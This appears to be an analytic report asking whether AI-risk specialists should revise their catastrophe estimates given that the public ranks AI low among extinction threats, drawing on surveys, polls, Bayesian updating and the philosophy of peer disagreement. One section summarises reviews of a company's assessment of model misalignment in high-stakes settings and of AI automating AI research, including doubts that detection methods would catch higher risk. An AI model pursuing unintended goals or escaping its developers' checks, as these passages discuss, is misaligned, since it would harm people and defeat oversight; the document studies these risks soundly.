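# Should AI Risk Specialists Lower Their Estimates Because the Public Ranks AI Low?

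## The specialists, their estimates and the question

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, either because people use them as weapons or because the systems act in ways nobody intended and nobody can stop. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who study this risk for a living put the probability of such a catastrophe at several percent or more, but the public has tended to rank AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as a threat.

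Suppose someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance learns that most people worry far more about other things. It isn't clear whether they have learned anything about AI or only about other people's opinions. To answer that, we need to know who the specialists are and what their estimates refer to, since specialists have estimated rather different things.

### Who counts as a specialist

A "specialist" here is a person who works on catastrophic or existential risk from AI. One clear example is Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Another is an analyst at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews companies' safety claims.

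Most people who build AI are not specialists in this sense. A machine-learning researcher can understand the systems very well and spend a career making training runs cheaper without ever reading the case that AI could end civilisation. Forecasters are another separate group. They are recognised for a record of accurate probabilities on questions about elections, wars and prices, most of which resolve within a year or two, and they need no background in computer science.

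People dispute the boundary because no group holds a credential that would settle it. Climate scientists can test a model of the atmosphere against a century of temperature records, and astronomers can count the asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes on which to test a method. A machine-learning researcher can therefore point to technical knowledge, a forecaster to a track record and a specialist to years spent on the question itself, and it isn't obvious which should count most.

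The choice of respondents partly determines the average estimate, because different groups give different answers. Forecasters from outside the field tend to give lower estimates than specialists. Specialists have usually entered the field because they already thought the risk was large, while researchers who find the same arguments weak go back to other work and are left out of surveys of specialists. People who worry about AI also fall into separate groups: academic computer scientists, campaigners for a pause in development, safety staff inside the companies, and researchers on present harms such as discrimination, who often call themselves AI ethicists.

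### The range of estimates

Two surveys and a few personal statements cover most of the range of estimates. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general. The organisers of a small meeting for leaders in existential-risk work polled the people due to attend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected the figures of several prominent individuals, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Hubinger at length on his estimate.

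| Who | Date | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (median) | Autumn 2023 | Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | None set | About 5% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| 59 leaders in existential-risk work (median) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
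| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | Reported September 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |

People cite the AI Impacts figure most often, but it is now dated. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their answers varied widely around the median. Depending on the wording of the question, between about 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They answered three years ago, and Axios describes large advances in the past year alone in how independently AI systems can work, in their hacking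 ability and in how much they speed up AI research.

The February 2026 poll comes closer to measuring specialists in the strict sense, but it is small, covering only the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the extremes were 5% and 95%. Critics objected that the organisers had drawn their guests largely from one intellectual circle, and the organisers largely agreed. The question could also be read in very different ways. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and one that might not make the future bad. Another declined to count any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence. So the 25% is probably higher than the estimate this group would give for existential catastrophe from AI in particular, though nobody can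 tell by how much.

Hubinger's estimate is the most alarming in the table because it covers only ten years. He gave it publicly, as a personal view, in September 2026, when his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The newspaper website GDN Online noted at the time that he did not explain how the extinction would happen.

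These figures cover different periods, and they can't be converted to a common scale with any confidence without knowing how each person spreads the risk over time. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, since there would be a 90% chance of surviving each of the seven and a bit decades. That would put Hubinger at more than double the median of the February poll. But a constant risk is a poor assumption, because many specialists expect the danger to cluster in the years when AI first overtakes people. Someone could therefore put 10% on the next decade and only a little more on the rest of the century.

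Some statements are conditional, which makes them even harder to compare. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, told readers that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. To get an overall probability from this, one would also need to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence that way.

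Specialists may also hold these numbers loosely. Axios suggests that inside an AI company a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. An engineer who says that a type of pump fails in 10% of cases has usually watched many pumps, whereas a specialist's 10% rests on arguments, analogies and the behaviour of much weaker systems. The specialist's number still has meaning, but there is more room for other people's opinions to shift it.

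### Present models and future ones

Hubinger's alarm is about future AI that uses its own abilities to build a smarter successor. In the same post, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported.

Outside reviewers have reached a similar view of the present risk. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its own models, and in August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the claim, and its best guess was that the risk was indeed low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, found its case "far from adequate for confidently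 ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. That kind of safety shrinks as capabilities grow. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much wider access to Anthropic's data and dealt with the risk from AI that automates AI research. It also accepted that the catastrophic risk from models of mid-July 2026 was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

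So someone can consistently believe that today's chatbots are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that AI has a 10% chance of causing one within ten years. A person who ranks AI low because the systems they use seem harmless may agree with METR and Hubinger about present models and have no opinion about later ones. In that case, they would not disagree with the specialists, even though their answer would make it look as if they did.

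### What worries AI experts in general

The specialists' focus on extinction and loss of control is not typical even of people who study the dangers of AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are.

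The experts rated five risks as most severe: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The specialists' central worry, AI that pursues goals nobody gave it, falls mainly under dangerous capabilities, a category that also includes misuse by people and malfunction. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and competition between developers 16.6%. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. When they imagined that governments and companies had adopted practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, and all 24 above 5%.

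These percentages refer to much smaller harms than Hubinger's, though the numbers look similar. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars, or did civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. A cyberattack on the banking system could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. As a rough calculation, if 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but few people who gave such answers can have had the end of humanity in mind. The researchers warn that their figures summarise beliefs, and that small changes to the severity scale could push a risk across the 10% line.

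The spread of concern is the more useful result. The 272 experts had three rounds to read one another's reasons and still saw serious danger in such different areas, so "the risk from AI" is not a single quantity on which experts hold one view and the public another. A fair comparison has to fix one outcome, and from here on this report uses existential catastrophe.

### Credence, odds and the three questions

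A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Odds are more convenient than percentages for working out how evidence should change a credence. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

Evidence acts on odds through a likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is short:

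new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a specialist with a credence of 10% in an existential catastrophe from AI reads a survey in which a sample of the public places AI near the bottom of a list of threats. We will call the public's ordering of the threats a lay ranking. Suppose also, for illustration, that the public would rank AI low with a probability of 60% if a catastrophe were coming and 80% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so the specialist's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:12 and the credence falls from 10% to about 7.7%. The same ratio would lower a colleague's credence from 25% to 20%. The colleague's credence falls by more percentage points, but the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

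Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds, turns the multiplication into addition. The specialist starts at −2.197, the survey contributes −0.288, and the result is −2.485. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, which makes it easy to see what each one contributes. Two surveys of the same public aren't independent, because the people surveyed follow the same news, so they don't contribute twice as much as one.

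The dispute over the public's ranking depends on three questions about this ratio. The first is whether a low lay ranking is evidence about the risk at all. It is not if the ratio equals 1, as it would if people ranked AI low for reasons unconnected with how dangerous it is, such as having hardly heard of the danger. The second is whether the ranking should lower or raise the specialist's estimate. A ratio below 1 would lower it, as most people would assume, but a ratio above 1 is also possible. A public that worries little may also demand few precautions, and low concern might then be more common in worlds that are heading for trouble. The third is how strong the evidence is. A ratio of 0.75 would leave the specialist's estimate much as it was, whereas a ratio of 0.1 would lower a credence of 10% to about 1%.

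## What public and elite threat rankings measure

Pollsters ask about the dangers of AI in at least four ways: which threat is most likely to wipe out humanity, how concerned people are about AI, how much AI matters to their vote, and what probability they give to a catastrophe. A person can sound alarmed in answer to one question and relaxed in answer to another without being inconsistent. Only the last question produces an answer in the same units as a specialist's estimate, and most of the polls behind the claim that the public ranks AI low did not include it.

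### The likeliest cause of extinction

That claim rests on questions about the causes of human extinction. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three threats, from a list of eleven, that were most likely to cause human extinction. According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence". AI came fifth, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. That lead is smaller than the poll's 3.8-point margin of error, so AI could have come sixth.

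These percentages are shares of people, so the 16% does not mean that the public gives AI a 16% chance of ending humanity. The question also had no deadline, and people could answer it even if they thought extinction was very unlikely. Someone who expects humanity to last another million years and someone who expects a nuclear war next year can both pick nuclear war as the most likely end, and their answers count equally.

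The number of threats each respondent can pick also affects the results. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a short list. 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. The 4% in 2023 and YouGov's 16% in 2025 do not establish a fourfold rise in worry. Someone who ranked nuclear war first, climate change second and AI third in both years would have counted towards AI's share only in YouGov's poll.

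A limit on choices can also lead people who take AI fairly seriously to leave it out. In YouGov's poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. Republicans may worry more about AI, or they may have had a choice left over because they didn't use one on climate change. But the limit can't explain most of AI's low ranking. The shares in the poll add up to about 2.3 choices for each person who named any cause, which means many people could have added AI without dropping another cause and didn't.

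People mention AI even less often when they have no list to choose from. In another Rethink Priorities poll, *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. They used a language model to help sort the answers into categories, then checked the results by hand.

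| Cause | Americans choosing it from a list, up to three choices (YouGov, 2025) | Britons naming it unprompted, three answers (Elsey and Moss, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, or weapons of mass destruction | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 37% |
| Asteroid, or any cosmic event | 22% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 9% |
| Volcano or tsunami, or any natural disaster | 15% | 10% |

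The columns are hard to compare directly because they cover two countries and different years. A closer comparison comes from YouGov's 2023 survey, which gave Britons a list. About 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who later named it without one. Climate change rose from 38% with a list to 58% without one, probably because nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, while most of YouGov's gave two. So AI's share fell in a format that raised the figures for other threats.

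Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, at which point they find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. For a specialist, the first explanation would mean that most people who didn't mention AI had made no judgement about it, while the second would mean that they had, and were more worried than they admitted.

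The 2023 American poll provides a little evidence on whether embarrassment makes people hide their worry about AI. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who hide an unpopular opinion will still report it honestly when they describe others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, whereas 9% had given that answer for themselves. The gap fits with some people hiding their worry, but it would look the same if people overestimate how worried everyone else is, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which was happening.

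The figures near the bottom of such lists deserve little trust. In YouGov's poll, 3% of adults and 6% of those under 30 chose a zombie apocalypse. Some of them were presumably joking or clicking at random, and the same people may have clicked on robots. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) excludes such polls from his comparison of American attitudes to AI because in one of them a fifth of the under-30s endorsed the claim that the Holocaust never happened. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random, put the same question to people and got a figure of 3%. Errors of this kind probably don't reverse the order of nuclear war and AI, since every poll of this type has found a wide gap between them, but they could easily account for a few points of AI's share.

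### Why a low rank does not mean a low probability

Suppose that someone orders the possible causes of extinction by probability and puts AI in place number k. Then k − 1 other causes are each at least as probable as AI. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if the causes don't overlap, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If p is the probability of extinction from AI, it follows that

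k × p ≤ 1, and so p ≤ 1/k.

A person who ranks AI fifth can therefore give it any probability from zero to 20%, and a person who ranks it third can go up to about 33%. A rank sets no minimum, and for the places AI usually takes, the maximum is above most of the specialists' estimates. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 10% probability could rank AI anywhere from first to tenth.

Suppose someone gives nuclear war a 40% chance of ending humanity this century and AI 15%. They rank AI well below nuclear war, and a poll that allowed only one choice would record no concern about AI from them. Yet their 15% is three times the median of about 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extremely bad outcomes, and it falls in the middle of Hinton's range of 10–20%. An imaginary specialist who gives AI 10% and nuclear war 1% would rank the two threats in the opposite order because they disagree so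 much with this person about nuclear war. If the specialist treated this person's opinions as evidence, they would raise their estimate for AI a little and for nuclear war a lot.

The reverse is just as possible. Someone who thinks humanity is practically indestructible might rank AI first while giving it only a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity. A specialist whose estimate is 10% would disagree with that person far more than with the one who ranked AI second.

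The causes also overlap, which makes the rankings harder to interpret. A specialist who worries about AI may have in mind an engineered virus that an AI system helped to design, or a war that began because an automated system misread a radar signal. A respondent who finds those scenarios plausible has to choose between "a pandemic", "nuclear war" and AI, and many would name the direct cause of death. So some respondents who chose nuclear war or a pandemic may fear something that a specialist would count under AI. None of the polls included a follow-up question to show how many.

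Surveys have to ask people directly to find out what level of risk they have in mind. In an earlier survey of Americans, which Elsey and Moss describe, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%. These respondents seem to have been more worried than AI researchers. Half of them gave a figure at least three times the researchers' median, even though the researchers were judging a wider set of bad outcomes with no deadline.

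The most common answer in the same survey, though, was about 1%. The median can be higher than that if many people answered close to zero and the rest gave a wide range of higher numbers. The median falls in a range that few people chose, between those who think the danger is negligible and those who think it is very serious, so it may describe hardly anyone's opinion.

People may also not have meant the 15% literally. A typical American who gave AI 15% and ranked it fifth would have to give each of the four causes above it at least 15%, which would put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 75% or more. The typical American probably doesn't think that. The median and the ranking came from different samples, so perhaps most of the people who ranked AI fifth would have given it 1%. Or respondents may have made up their numbers on the spot, since stated probabilities for rare disasters shift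 a good deal with the format of the answer.

People sound calmer when they answer in words. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll used a scale that started at "not at all likely", and 9% of Americans rated extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, rising to 22% within fifty years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". A YouGov poll from the same spring set no deadline, and 17% said "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely". Some of the difference must come from the labels "somewhat" and "moderately", but respondents with no deadline could also consider events centuries away.

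All of this is consistent with a median of 15%, which a person can reasonably call "slightly likely". A specialist who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity over the next fifty years might tick the same box, and would then be counted in the majority who don't expect it to.

### Concern about AI

Questions about concern give a very different impression. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll published by Quinnipiac University on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). Only 11% were not concerned at all. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the public agrees with the specialists, and is perhaps more concerned than some of them.

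Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That seems right if "a risk" can be very small. The respondents were reacting to something that "could potentially" happen, and a person can be, and arguably should be, very concerned about a 1% chance that everyone dies.

Rethink Priorities had pointed out the difficulty three years earlier, when a YouGov poll found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race. A respondent who says "very concerned" might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, that they feel anxious about it, or some mix of these. So the researchers asked separately about probability and about worry in daily life. They found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI on their lives or on society, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Expecting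 AI to do more harm than good in general predicted worry better than believing in extinction did, possibly because a threat such as losing a job is more definite.

That finding dates from early in the public debate, and attitudes have since become much more negative. Roser reports that in June 2026 the Pew Research Center found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Concern about extinction has grown unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the concerned share rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups have seen the same advances in AI, so political identity or the news each side follows must explain some of the change. The rise in concern also followed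 public warnings from specialists, so it is harder to treat as independent support for those warnings.

Much of the public's concern about AI is about misuse, politics and the economy rather than extinction or loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, in which AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both ranked above climate change, which led AI by 18 points in YouGov's question about extinction.

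YouGov's August 2025 poll and Chapman's spring 2026 survey don't establish that AI overtook climate change between the two dates, though opinion may well have moved. A fear of AI in politics is a fear of faked videos and automated propaganda, and it needn't have anything to do with the end of humanity. Chapman also split AI into several fears, including AI at work, AI in personal relationships and AI's effect on the environment, so its list has no single rank for AI to compare with the fifth place in YouGov's.

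Outside the United States, the results depend heavily on the country. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included the development of AI. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, note that this put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. Job losses, misuse and loss of human control were all common fears. Many respondents described AI that "takes control", so at least some of the public's worry is about the same thing as the specialists'. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. A specialist who wants to defer to public opinion would therefore have to choose which country's opinion to follow.

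### Importance to voters

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind or how often people name it as important, and AI ranks low on it almost everywhere. The most useful poll asked the same people about both salience and likelihood. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents this survey of 3,008 registered American voters, which the magazine The Argument ran around the start of June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The poll also found that 25% of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

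Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25 of the 27 percentage points) left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. Since 6% named AI in all, around two thirds of those who named it do not think it likely to end humanity. These fractions are rough because the published figures are rounded. Whether voters name AI as a top issue is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is.

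Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. That may be right, but there are also more practical reasons. People who choose their top issues are thinking about an election. A voter might believe that AI has a fair chance of ending humanity in 2060, see no difference between the two candidates on AI, and have rent due on Friday. Naming the cost of living would then be sensible and would not show that the voter had privately discounted the risk, so "Don't care" in the title is an overstatement.

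Other polls before the November 2026 midterm elections fit this pattern. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the top priorities in Gallup's October poll. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

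In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living appeared in 93% of the answers, and AI and data centres together in 6%. The staff were predicting what voters would care about, so their answers don't show how dangerous they themselves think AI is, even though the result might look like a low elite ranking.

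Voters can also come to care about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike officials who support building data centres in their area, and only 8% like them for it. If AI rises in the rankings of important issues over the next few years, it may be because of local building plans and lost jobs. A specialist who had lowered their estimate when AI ranked near the bottom would then seem obliged to raise it again, though neither revision would have had anything to do with the probability of a catastrophe.

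### The World Economic Forum's elite ranking

An elite ranking is the order of threats given by leaders in business, government and academia who are not specialists in AI risk. The best-known one comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses 1,302 of the responses to a survey of the Forum's network in August and September 2025. People from business made up 38% of the sample, academics 24%, civil society 13%, and governments and international organisations 10% each. More than a third of the respondents lived in Europe and about a fifth in North America.

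AI's rank depends almost entirely on the time horizon. Out of 33 risks, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. On a separate question about which single risk was most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, it ranked eighth, with 4% of the votes.

The ten-year list also reverses part of the public's order. The public put AI below nuclear war and pandemics. The leaders ranked AI fifth, behind extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical changes to the Earth's systems, and misinformation, and neither infectious disease nor the category that contains nuclear weapons made their top ten. Anyone who cites the public's ranking as a reason to lower a specialist's estimate would have to explain why the leaders ranked AI above these two threats.

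Anyone using these ranks as evidence needs to know what the respondents were rating. They scored each risk from 1 to 7 for its "likely impact (severity)", considering people, the economy and natural resources worldwide, and the organisers averaged the scores. A respondent could read "likely impact" as the impact if the event happened, or as the impact weighted by its probability. An improbable but enormous danger would score very differently under the two readings.

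Imagine a respondent who agrees with Hubinger and gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. That outcome deserves a 7. In the other 90% of cases they expect moderate trouble, which they would score 3. If they weigh the outcomes by probability, AI gets

0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4.

Suppose a respondent weights each threat's severity by its likelihood and is certain that extreme weather will do damage worth a 5. They will rank extreme weather far above AI, even if they believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction and extreme weather has none. The scale stops at 7, so they can score extinction only two points above a bad drought. If the same respondent scored only the worst case, AI would get a 7 and rank first.

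The definition of the risk is also very broad, covering intended and unintended negative consequences of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. A banker who fears a wave of redundancies and a philosopher who fears extinction would be scoring the same item. So neither the fifth place nor the 30th shows whether elites agree with the specialists. The respondents were somewhat less gloomy about technology than about the other categories of risk, with 18% expecting a calm or stable technological outlook over ten years.

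The World Economic Forum suggests that AI's two-year rank was low because respondents saw its harms as still fairly distant, or as part of more pressing risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation would fit well with what Hubinger and METR have concluded about present models. The second is another example of the problem of overlapping causes, since a respondent who had already scored misinformation highly might not want to count AI-generated falsehoods again under AI.

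The ranking can also change quickly. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that the only technological risk in the 2022 edition's ten-year top ten was a general one about adverse technological advances, in eighth place. The 2026 ranks and YouGov's extinction poll are both based on answers that are now more than a year old, so they predate the sharp rise in public attention to AI risk in September 2026.

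### Where the answers conflict with the specialists

A specialist who believes that AI is the most likely cause of extinction this century disagrees with most of the people in YouGov's poll about how the causes rank. Respondents could choose up to three causes, but only 16% chose AI. Another 10% did not know, so about three quarters chose only other causes. This disagreement would bear directly on the specialist's estimate for AI only if people ranked AI low because they gave it a low probability, and the ranking polls don't show whether they did.

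The concern polls don't contradict the specialists either, and taken at face value they tend to support them. The issue polls measure what people want politicians to deal with. The World Economic Forum's scores combine probability with impact, and cover both extinction and unemployment, so a respondent could have exactly the same probability estimate as a specialist and still give AI a middling score.

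Only the stated probabilities show open disagreement, and only with part of the public. A specialist with a credence of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. A person who gives the most common answer, 1%, has odds of 1 to 99. Those odds are 11 times lower, a gap of about 2.4 in log-odds. The median respondent, at 15%, has odds about 1.6 times higher than the specialist's, a log-odds gap of less than 0.5 in the opposite direction. This specialist is therefore much closer to the median than to the most common answer, and a colleague at 25% would be above both.

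Many people answer 1% or "not at all likely" when asked directly about AI risk, and they are the ones who contradict the specialists. AI's low rank in a list of threats is a poor measure of how many such people there are, because it also reflects the answers of people who think AI is very dangerous but nuclear war is even more dangerous.

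## Whether the public are the specialists' epistemic peers

A person who gives AI a 1% chance of ending humanity does disagree with a specialist who gives it 10%. How much weight the specialist should give that disagreement depends on how good a judge the other person is. Philosophers have mainly studied disagreements between equally good judges, whom they call epistemic peers, and they have defined a peer in two ways.

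The stricter definition requires equal evidence and equal ability. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, pictures two people who have seen the same evidence and arguments and have no reason to think either is better at assessing them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers only accuracy. On this definition, you count someone as a peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

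Most of the public have never read the specialists' arguments, so they fail the stricter test, but they might still pass Elga's. Someone who has studied astrology for thirty years knows far more about it than her neighbour does, but the neighbour is just as likely to be right about who will win the next election. If the literature on AI catastrophe predicts the future no better than astrology does, reading all of it doesn't make a specialist more accurate either. A credence is supposed to be accurate, so Elga's definition is more useful here.

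### Two diners and a bill

Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. You do the sum in your head and get $43 each, but a friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers differed, each of you was right equally often. Neither of you is tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses this case to argue that you should become much less confident in $43, and should probably end up about equally confident in both answers.

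Hardly anyone disputes what you should do about the bill, and conciliationists think the same holds for disagreements between peers in general. Richard Feldman, in a passage that Kelly quotes, recommends suspending judgement when someone "every bit as sensible, serious, and careful as oneself" has reviewed the same information and reached the opposite conclusion. Elga argues for the view by considering what would happen if you favoured your own answers. Suppose you and an equally good friend judge a long series of close horse races, and each time you disagree you stay 70% confident that you were right. After 100 disagreements you would credit yourself with about 70 correct calls and your friend with 30, and conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had told you who won any of the races.

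Kelly rejects conciliationism because it seems to ignore how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20% in some claim. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, and a peer misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly moves as far as the person who misread it. On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the original evidence still counts after they compare answers, so the person who read it correctly should end up well below 50%.

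Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that conciliationism covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement itself. The person who said 80% must respond to the disagreement and also correct an earlier mistake, so the two people are not equally rational even if both end at 50%.

Kelly's view would help a specialist who has weighed the evidence correctly. But a specialist who has weighed it badly feels just as sure, and neither can tell by introspection which one they are. The view therefore gives someone deciding what to believe a reason to recheck the evidence, but little reason to discount disagreement.

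Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence. If it supports a range, two people inside the range can disagree slightly without either having to change their estimate. That is plausible for AI, where the evidence is thin, so a specialist at 12% needn't adjust for a colleague at 9%. It's much less plausible for a specialist at 25% and a member of the public at 1%, whose odds differ by a factor of 33. Christensen points out that even if a range of answers is reasonable, a very wide gap suggests that at least one person is outside it.

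### An absurd answer

Christensen then changes the case so that the friend announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill. You should barely change your view in response. This seems to be a problem for conciliationism, because the obvious reason to dismiss the friend's answer is that $450 is wrong, and that is what you and the friend disagree about.

Christensen's explanation is that you used a better method. You checked that one share doesn't exceed the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently didn't. You could have said before the meal that an answer that passes this check deserves more trust than one that fails it, so your reason for favoring your own answer doesn't depend on having got $43.

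Elga discusses a similar case, with answers of $28 and $280. He then supposes that your friend finds your answer as ridiculous as you find hers, and that when this has happened before, each of you has had to admit being wrong about half the time. In that case, you can't dismiss her answer, however absurd it seems.

The dispute about AI looks more like Elga's version. Many specialists find it absurd that anyone could be 99% sure that building machines more capable than people won't end in disaster, while plenty of other people find extinction by software absurd. The sceptics can quickly check their view against humanity's record of surviving every danger so far, but no such machines existed during that time. That check is therefore much weaker than the arithmetic that rules out a share larger than the whole bill, and neither side can dismiss the other's answer the way a diner can dismiss a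 $450 share.

### The argument for moving

If the public were the specialists' peers, conciliationism would tell the specialists to give ground. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Much of the public gives existential catastrophe from AI a far lower probability than specialists do.
2. Specialists have no independent reason to think themselves more reliable than the public on this question.
3. People who have no independent reason to think themselves more reliable than those who disagree with them should move substantially towards them.
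4. So specialists should lower their estimates substantially.

Premise 1 is true of only part of the public. The median answer in Rethink Priorities' survey was about 15%, so a specialist at 10% who moved towards it would raise their estimate. The argument therefore has to be about the people near 1%, and it is incomplete without a reason to give them more weight than the people at 30%.

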